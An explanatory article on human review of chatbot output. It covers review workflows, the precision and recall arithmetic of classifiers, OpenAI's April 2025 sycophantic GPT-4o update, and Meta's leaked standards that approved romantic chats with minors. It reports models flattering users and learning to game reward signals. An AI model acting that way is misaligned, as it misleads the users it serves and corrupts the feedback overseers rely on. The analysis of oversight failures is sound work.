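# Human review of chatbot conversations before and after deployment

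## How people review chatbot conversations

In human review of chatbot conversations, people check what a chatbot writes to its users. The reviewers may be doctors, support agents, contractors or a company's own safety staff. They may read a reply before the user does, during the conversation, or weeks later. Organisations do this to catch wrong or harmful answers, to notice users who are in danger or who threaten others, and to improve the software. For example, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, improve its models.

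What a reviewer can do about a bad reply depends first of all on how the reply came about.

### Where a reply comes from

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation piece by piece. OpenAI says the developer first shows the model a vast amount of human knowledge over months, a stage called pre-training, and then trains it further to bring its answers closer to what people value and prefer. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the sources of training data as public text from the internet, data from partner organisations, and material provided by users, human trainers and researchers. Trainers write good answers or mark which of two answers is better. Training on many such examples shifts the model towards answers like those the trainers wrote or preferred.

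A hospital or shop that wants a chatbot usually takes a finished model from a developer and adapts it. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025), a Wharton School white paper for executives, describes the usual ways to do this. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which might forbid the chatbot to discuss prices. The operator can also connect a store of documents. Software splits these into short passages, finds the ones that best match the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. An operator with many past conversations can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the operator's own examples.

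Randomness also affects a chatbot's answers. Operators can set how much of it goes into the choice of words, and unless they set it very low, the same question may get different answers at different times. A reviewer who approves one answer therefore cannot be sure that the next will be acceptable.

A hospital's chatbot might wrongly tell a patient that she may drink coffee on the morning of her surgery. If the leaflet it used is out of date, the hospital can replace the leaflet. If the leaflet is correct but the software retrieved a passage about a different procedure, the hospital needs to change how it divides and searches its documents. If the model received the right passage but contradicted it, the hospital can clarify the system prompt and, if that fails, train the model further or use a different one. A reviewer who sees only the conversation may not be able to distinguish these causes,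 so reviewers also need a record of the instructions and passages the model received.

### The moments at which a person can step in

People can first review a chatbot before release, when they decide whether to approve a model, or a set of example replies, for use. Reviewers have the most influence at this stage because one decision covers every later conversation, but they also know the least, because they see only answers to questions that someone thought to ask. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a ChatGPT update that passed the company's checks in April 2025. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts.

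Approval before sending means that a person checks each AI-written reply before the recipient sees it. This is the only arrangement in which a reviewer can routinely stop individual mistakes from reaching users. It takes staff time for every message, and it works only if the reviewer actually reads each one. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a habit known as automation bias.

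A handoff transfers a live conversation from the chatbot to a human agent. The user may ask for one, or software may start it. Meincke and Terwiesch suggest either letting the chatbot call for help when it is uncertain or having a second chatbot follow the conversation and alert a person. The human agent then has full control of what the user reads next, but only if something triggers the handoff, and a chatbot that is wrong and gives no sign of doubt will continue the conversation alone.

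Review after sending cannot take back a reply that has reached the user. It can lead to action on the user's account or a change in the software, and if it comes quickly, it may still help the person concerned. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, for example, describes routing the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small trained team with authority to ban accounts.

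Organisations can combine reviews at several of these moments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, it does less damage. Engineers call this defence-in-depth.

The split between human and machine work varies a good deal. Meincke and Terwiesch describe six workflows and illustrate them with an imaginary patient who is preparing for surgery and wants to know when to stop eating, when to arrive and when she can go home.

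| Workflow | Who answers the patient | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human reply, later AI audit | A staff member | An AI system searches past chats for staff mistakes and reports them to management |
| 2. Human reply, live AI audit | A staff member | An AI system follows the conversation and alerts the staff member to an error, such as a wrong co-payment, while the patient is still there |
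| 3. AI options, human choice | A staff member, who picks from a few options, such as suitable doctors | The staff member, before answering |
| 4. AI draft, human reply | A staff member, who sends a message that the AI system has prepared in full | The staff member, who reads, edits and approves it |
| 5. AI reply, live human audit | The chatbot | A staff member, who approves replies before they appear or takes over when the chatbot cannot help |
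| 6. AI reply, later human audit | The chatbot | Management, which reads finished chats from time to time, perhaps with AI help |

In the top two rows, the machine reviews the person's work. In the rows below, people write less and less until they only check what the machine wrote, and in the last row they check it too late to help that patient. A staff member who sends an AI draft and one who approves a chatbot's replies both pass on text that a machine wrote, but the second may give each message less attention because they may oversee several chatbots at once. The saving comes from overseeing several at once, and Meincke and Terwiesch leave open how many one person can manage. Their paper is a planning guide and does not test the workflows against one another.

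They do advise matching the workflow to the risk. Staff should keep most of the control where an error would be serious or would break a rule, and the chatbot can answer by itself where requests are many and simple. They also describe a gradual route in which the organisation starts with people answering every request, fine-tunes a model on the records, and then tests the chatbot on situations that staff have already handled to estimate how reliable it is. That final test is a form of approval before release, and it is fairly demanding because the questions come from real customers.

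### Choosing what to read

Approval before sending settles the matter of selection, since someone reads every reply. After sending, an organisation has to choose.

The staff of a small service can read every conversation. But at three minutes each, a million conversations take 50,000 hours to read, or roughly 28 people working full time for a year. Reading everything also exposes every user's private affairs to strangers, in most cases for no benefit. Reviewers still miss errors, because they get tired and because some errors aren't apparent from the text alone. For example, a reviewer without medical training may approve a wrong dose.

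Reading a random sample takes far less work than reading every conversation. Each conversation has the same chance of selection, so the sample gives a fair estimate of how common a fault is. No other method of selection does this, but a random sample misses anything rare.

User complaints cost the organisation almost nothing to collect and often point directly to a fault. But they depend on the user noticing the fault, minding it and bothering to report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which AI judges, language models that grade a chatbot's replies, searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to users. In one conversation, the user wanted a polished message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams,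 and ChatGPT wrote it. The person with reason to complain was the intended recipient, who was not in the conversation.

Complaints also need someone to read them. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's European form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies about self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one answer within two weeks, and it did not indicate which report it concerned. Someone may have read the other reports, but a user in that position would have no way of knowing.

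Large services rely mainly on classifiers, programs that sort messages or conversations into categories such as "possible threat" or "no concern". When a classifier's score passes a set threshold, the software flags the conversation as possibly needing human attention and adds it to the review queue. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools and describes possible human review of what they flag.

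A classifier detects only the kinds of trouble it was built to detect. Human investigators with a fixed assignment have the same limitation. OpenAI used such investigators in 2024, and the Khaleej Times (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that they were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while disturbing conversations were spreading, and that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Classifiers can also miss unusual wording. One user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, had created a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. The safety classifier did not react to the symbols alone, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis contacts.

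The remaining method is to send reviewers the replies in which the model has low confidence. It suits questions at the edge of what the chatbot knows, but it misses every error the model makes confidently. In an example from Sheahan, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and, each time the user questioned this, repeated that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. A filter for low-confidence replies would probably have missed that conversation, but the search for worsening mood found it because the user kept objecting. Conversations in which mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which makes mood a useful hint. Sheahan gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many harmless conversations a reviewer would have to read for each real fault.

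### Precision, recall and the length of the queue

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier selects conversations for review. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that needed attention. When it is low, reviewers waste time on conversations that didn't need it. Recall is the share of conversations needing attention that the classifier flagged. When it is low, reviewers miss people who are in trouble.

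An invented example shows how the two interact. A chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 need human attention. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000.

| | Needs attention | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 conversations that need attention, a recall of 90%. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%, and a reviewer opens about eleven false alarms for every real case. At three minutes each, the queue takes about 545 hours. Precision is low even though the classifier is right about 99% of harmless conversations, because they outnumber the others by 999 to 1. If 10,000 of the million conversations needed attention instead of 1,000, the same classifier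 would have a precision of about 48%.

The operator can shorten the queue by raising the threshold. If the stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless conversations but catches 80% of the real cases, the queue falls to 5,795 conversations and about 290 hours of review, but the number of missed cases doubles from 100 to 200. Reducing both requires a better classifier. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests that the pressure to shorten the queue is real. It describes a tiny group unable to keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

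Reviewers find the false alarms when they read the flagged conversations, but the 100 missed cases are among the 989,110 unflagged ones, about one in 9,900. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain none of them about nine times out of ten. Reviewers would have to read for about 495 hours on average to find one, nearly as long as they need for the whole queue.

Finding no cases in a sample doesn't prove much either. By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, when a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 1,000 that is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed cases among the unflagged conversations. The operator, who knows only of the 900 cases in the queue, could not rule out that the classifier was catching fewer than a quarter of the total.

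Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran into both difficulties with real data in *Beyond Simulations*. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The team randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to research use and had an AI judge check each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

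For the September 2025 half of the data, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of four runs. They received 276 conversations and confirmed 45 (16%). They couldn't sustain that much reading, so for the December half the team required three flags out of four. The clinicians then received 68 conversations and confirmed 35 (51%). The stricter rule would still have caught the serious failures in the September data, which were three conversations about self-injury in which Ash offered no crisis contacts. The judge had flagged each of them at least three times.

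To look for cases the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 conversations from the full set without knowing what it had flagged. They found six with real signs of risk. The judge had flagged all six and five others, for a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 100%. Its false alarm rate, five in 594, is close to the invented classifier's 1%. Its precision was much higher mainly because about one conversation in 100 involved risk, compared with one in 1,000 on the invented service. The recall estimate is based on only six cases, and its confidence interval extends down to 54%.

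Ash had given crisis contacts in all six of those conversations, so the sample contained no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 conversations in 20,000. A sample of this size would probably miss failures as rare as the three that the audit had already found. Three failures in 20,000 conversations would appear in a random 600 only 0.09 times on average. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect rare but serious misses.

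Another way to look for misses is to hide unflagged conversations in the reviewers' queue. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a project to pick out the mental-health conversations from a larger OpenAI test collection, mixed 150 conversations that an AI screen had rejected into the set that three clinicians reviewed. The clinicians did not know which these were, so they could not simply agree with the software. If they judged more than 5% of the 150 relevant, the team studied the misses, wrote a broader search instruction and screened the rejected conversations again. The method works when misses are fairly common. In the invented example above, 150 unflagged conversations would contain 0.015 missed cases on average, so the share judged relevant would almost certainly stay below 5%.

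### Where the results go

An organisation can train its model on replies that reviewers have corrected or graded. This changes how the model behaves with everyone, including in conversations that no reviewer has seen. The process is slow, and it spreads the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgement. Users' ratings can also lead to training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation when a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if the user has otherwise opted out.

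Changes to the operator's instructions and documents take effect much sooner and need no access to the model's training, but they affect only that operator's chatbot. Meincke and Terwiesch warn that overloading the system prompt can make the answers worse, so an operator who adds a new rule after every bad conversation may end up with a less reliable chatbot. Facts such as return policies belong in the document store, where staff can update them without changing the instructions.

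Operators can also use review results to update the classifiers and their thresholds. Each "false alarm" or "real case" from a reviewer is a labelled example for the next version of the classifier, and the operator can tell from the length of the queue whether the threshold suits the staff available, as with Ash. But a classifier that learns only from its own queue learns mostly about its false alarms. The cases it missed never reached a reviewer, so the next version is likely to miss the same kind again unless the operator adds conversations from random samples or complaints.

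Finally, a reviewer can act on an individual case. In customer service, this may mean writing to the customer with the right answer. At OpenAI, it may mean a warning, a limit on the account or a ban, and the user can appeal. Some cases go to outside bodies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child exploitation material, from January to June 2026. These actions can matter a great deal to the people involved, but they don't change the model, so the next user who writes the same words may get the same reply.

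## OpenAI's approval of a ChatGPT update in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. This fault is known as sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the checks the update went through, some staff's doubts and the reasons for launching it anyway.

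### The checks before release

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, teams tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model and ran a series of checks on it.

| Check | What it involved | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI used the scores as a rough guide and mentions no pass mark |
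| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful | No, the testers could only advise |
| Safety evaluations | Tests mainly for direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Yes |
| Red teaming | People inside and outside the company attacked the model to find weaknesses, but only if it was among the most advanced or came with a risky new product | OpenAI lists it among the safety evaluations and says it always counted in final decisions |
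| Small A/B tests | A small number of users got the new model, and staff compared their thumbs up and down, preferences and usage with those of other users | OpenAI mentions no rule, but good results decided the April launch |

A model that calls a well-meaning user's bad idea brilliant could pass every launch-blocking test, because those tests mostly checked whether a model would help people with bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but used the results mostly to track progress.

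No check in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, discouraged it and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Khaleej Times article, a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

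### Thumbs up as a reward signal

In a late stage of training called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. At OpenAI, the scores combine several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

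User ratings are often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But a user who asks whether her business plan is sound can tell immediately if the answer is pleasant, while she may need a year to find out if it is right. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believes that the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

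This can happen even when each change looks harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.4 points higher, and the total is a weighted average of the three.

| Weights | Lead of the honest reply |
|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.20 |
| 80% primary, 20% one new signal | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
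| 60% primary, 20% each new signal | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04 |

If a team tests each new signal separately, the honest reply still scores higher, but when both signals are used the flattering reply scores higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. The real update was more complicated, since it also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. But OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It said that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have made the model more flattering when combined. According to the Khaleej Times, staff who examined the update afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

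In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the effect of raising such a weight. They trained a program to predict which chatbot replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They then used its predictions as a reward signal at three different weights and tested the resulting models on live users. At the moderate weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%.

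The tone became more cheerful, and the most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Users had often given hearts to friendly farewells, so farewells scored well. The predictor was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. Users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, often in emotional conversations, so the figures may not apply to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT. They do show a model becoming somewhat less useful as it learned the surface features of popular replies.

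Researchers had seen a similar effect in simulations before the April update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to infer people's political opinions from their questions and to agree strongly with those opinions, even on harmful issues.

Training may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the rollback. The earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from that instruction, which staff could simply delete.

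### The decision to launch

The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good. The winning version, called HH inside OpenAI, was one of a handful of finalists. The Khaleej Times reported that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. How often users returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

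These results were weaker evidence than they appeared. Training had rewarded replies that users liked, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the replies. If users prefer flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. Measuring whether users return each day has a similar weakness, because a chatbot that tends to prolong conversations may well bring people back.

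According to OpenAI, some hands-on testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had found HH off because its replies did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

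OpenAI mainly lacked a way to measure the testers' unease if it was only vague. But if they had already identified the fault, the main problem was that they lacked the authority to stop the launch. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results, but neither establishes whether it was.

OpenAI decided to launch the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

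### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday 28 April they began to restore an earlier version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published that week, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave ChatGPT's weekly audience as 500 million people,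 a rough idea of how many may have used the updated model in those few days.

Two days of public use revealed a fault that the A/B test had missed, probably because the test reduced conversations to averages. Each user in the test saw only the replies the model gave them and had no particular reason to object to praise. After the release, people could complain in public, where others who had not received the praise could judge whether it was deserved.

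The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that, according to Altman, the company's chief executive, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The Khaleej Times reported that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A tester who compares each version only with the previous one can easily miss a fault that grows a little with every update.

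### What a veto would cost

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. It would act on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results looked good.

The April case supports this policy only modestly. It is a single example in which testers' doubts were right. OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers doubted updates that then caused no trouble, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often such doubts are right.

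As a hypothetical example, suppose testers examine 40 updates, four of which have a serious behavioural fault. They object to three of the four faulty updates and nine of the 36 sound ones. Recall is 75%, but precision is 25%, because nine of the twelve objections are false alarms. If each objection delays a launch by a week, the company catches three bad updates at the expense of nine weeks of needless delay. The veto is therefore worthwhile if a bad launch does more harm than three weeks of needless delay.

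At five major updates a year, the nine false alarms would be spread over eight years, or about one lost week a year. That seems a small loss for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A company that applied the same veto to every minor adjustment would lose far more time. This is a difficulty for OpenAI, which also concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

Some objections will also be matters of taste. Testers who have spent months with one version may dislike any change of tone, even one most users would welcome. A temporary hold would deal with this better than a permanent veto. The testers would have to show the replies that bothered them and describe the fault, and the company would then have a fixed number of days to test for it before deciding. In April, this would have delayed an update that had no urgent deadline in either account.

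### Turning an impression into a measurement

Staff could have checked at least two parts of the objection to HH by counting how often the model praised the user and how often it tried to prolong the conversation. Han and colleagues did a similar count and found "bye" in 0.72% of the original model's replies and 2.8% of the most heavily trained model's. A rise in such a count does not prove that a model has become worse, but reviewers can use it to decide which replies to read.

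A blind comparison can test the overall impression. Twenty testers might each talk to the old and new versions without knowing which is which, then say which flatters more. If the versions were equally flattering, 15 or more testers would choose the new one only about 2% of the time, so that result would be much better evidence than a few colleagues saying that something feels off.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate comparison that Meta used for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters saw one reply from each model at every turn, and software randomly chose which reply to continue the conversation from, so the history did not favour either model.

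They also tested how much rater agreement matters. Three raters judged the same pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a scoring program on the pairs where all three agreed. Measured against one randomly chosen rater, the program's accuracy stayed at 59% after training. On pairs where all three raters agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%. Single ratings were too noisy to show the improvement, and a launch test in which only one person judges each conversation could miss a real change in behaviour for the same reason.

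Testers can measure sycophancy more exactly on factual questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it, and excludes errors the model would make anyway. Testers can therefore give the model the same false claim in two versions, one neutral and one stated as the user's own opinion. If the model endorses the claim 8% of the time in the neutral version and 20% in the other, sycophancy accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points. The cereal cafe idea has no correct answer, but testers could compare the model's verdict when the user presents the idea as their own with its verdict when they present it as a competitor's.

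Unusually good scores can also be a warning. Meta's twelfth version won 70.7% of automated comparisons with its predecessor on ordinary users' conversations, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. When it went live, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the win rate below 65%, because a higher one suggests the model has learned to exploit the scoring program. This rule might not have stopped HH, because users in the A/B test did prefer it. Meta measured success by engagement, which flattery can raise.

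### Later launches

OpenAI did test GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the model, describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

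The figures from live use are more convincing, since a model trained to improve a score may improve more on that score than in real conversations. But these figures are only relative, so it is unclear how common flattery remained. The card's sycophancy section also gives no score that would have blocked the launch.

Many users disliked GPT-5's colder manner. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that their complaints forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, and that Altman acknowledged the company had botched the launch. Users also objected that OpenAI had immediately cut off access to the older models, as Platformer noted. Still, a sycophancy score only shows whether a model flatters too much, so a company that wants to approve a model's personality also needs a test for replies that are too cold or too critical.

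Pressure to increase usage continued. According to the Khaleej Times, Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in early December and that making ChatGPT popular became a new priority. A formal veto matters most at times like this, when the people who want to launch have good usage figures and a deadline.

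By 2026 OpenAI was testing more kinds of behaviour before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI used representative prompts to estimate how often the model would produce forbidden content in traffic like that of real users. The same approach could estimate how often a model flatters people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act on its own, and they mostly cover breaking restrictions and deceiving users. The card also reports that the model did better than its predecessor in simulated conversations about emotional reliance. Its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment contain no separate sycophancy score like GPT-5's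 and do not mention anyone approving the model's tone.

OpenAI may do more than it publishes. The blogger thezvi complained in *GPT-5.6* that the company's system cards leave out much that Anthropic's include. Sycophancy has remained a concern. In October 2026, the Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus.hu) described a growing effort at OpenAI to have ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Opinions differ on whether this has worked. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* cites complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever. A reporter's five tests suggested otherwise, but five are too few to settle the matter.

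For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also took conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models and checked whether the new model made the same mistakes. This use of feedback avoids part of the April problem because a pleasant reply got no credit unless it was correct.

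## Meta's written standards with approved example replies

A company can also approve a chatbot's behaviour one example at a time, before it trains the model. Meta did this in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that Reuters made public in August 2025. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the main Reuters article, staff and contractors used the document to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

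According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* reports that the document contains sample prompts with replies marked acceptable or unacceptable, and the reasoning behind each mark.

### How one example affects many conversations

A contractor who grades chatbot replies will rarely find the exact conversation in the rulebook, so she looks for the closest example and applies the same reasoning. If the rulebook lists a joke with a teenager about skipping homework as acceptable, one contractor might pass a joke about skipping a class and another might pass one about missing an exam, although the people who approved the homework joke never saw either conversation.

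The grades then go into training, either directly or through a scoring program like the one Meta built for its chatbot characters from raters' choices. Such a program can apply the contractors' interpretation of the rulebook to millions of replies that no person reads.

The document acknowledged that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That distinction can easily disappear in training. As a simplified example, suppose a chatbot can answer a teenager's romantic message by changing the subject, which scores 0.3 for engagement, or by flirting, which scores 0.6. An unacceptable reply loses one point.

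| Mark given to flirting | Score for changing the subject | Score for flirting | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 0.3 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | Changing the subject |
| Acceptable | 0.3 | 0.6 | Flirting |

The approvers may have meant only to tolerate the flirting, but once the penalty is gone, the model learns to prefer it.

### The examples that caused the outcry

Reuters described rulings on many subjects.

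| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic conversation and role play, and praise of a child's looks | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| Health | A false claim that crystals are a usual treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice with words such as "I recommend" |
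| Public figures | An invented story that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if labelled untrue | The same story without the label |
| Violent images | An elderly person being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

The examples about children caused the most anger. They included compliments on the body of a shirtless eight-year-old and lines of physical intimacy in role play with a minor. The age limit in the table is also strange, because the ban on describing children as sexually desirable covered only those under 13, while Meta offered its chatbots to users aged 13 and older, as Horwitz reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025). The ban therefore didn't cover the teenagers who were allowed to use the chatbots.

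Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was authentic. He said the company had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romantic role play with adults, and declined to share the revised document.

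These examples are hard to see as a mere slip, because someone had worked out sample replies and set an age limit. If Meta did have a stricter policy elsewhere, contractors who followed the standards were grading replies in ways that contradicted it. *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Her explanation suggests that the rules themselves were too weak, whereas Stone's was that Meta had a sound policy and wrote it down wrongly.

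### Inquiries, new rules and a court order

The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation as chairman of the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he demanded every draft and final version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, and records of who had changed the rules, when and why. Senator Edward Markey had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots. He repeated the request in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (Markey, 2025) and wrote that the company had disregarded the first one.

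Forty-four attorneys general also responded, in a letter published by their national association, NAAG (2025). They were alarmed that AI assistants appeared to be breaking criminal laws in their jurisdictions. Many of them had already written to Meta in May about sexualised content from its celebrity chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered Meta, OpenAI and several other companies to provide information.

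Meta soon gave its contractors new guidelines, which Business Insider obtained. TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025) reports that they prohibit romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and forbid giving minors advice about intimacy. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the new document again sorts content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

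The company also limited teenagers to characters for education and creativity, then in January 2026 blocked them from all its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. Communicate Online's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* notes that teenagers could still use the main assistant. Meta identified teenagers by their stated birthdates and by age-prediction software, so a teenager who gave a false birthdate could still reach the characters if the software also misjudged their age.

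That same month, a court in New Mexico released internal Meta messages that the state's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved letting minors use companion chatbots after safety staff warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents".

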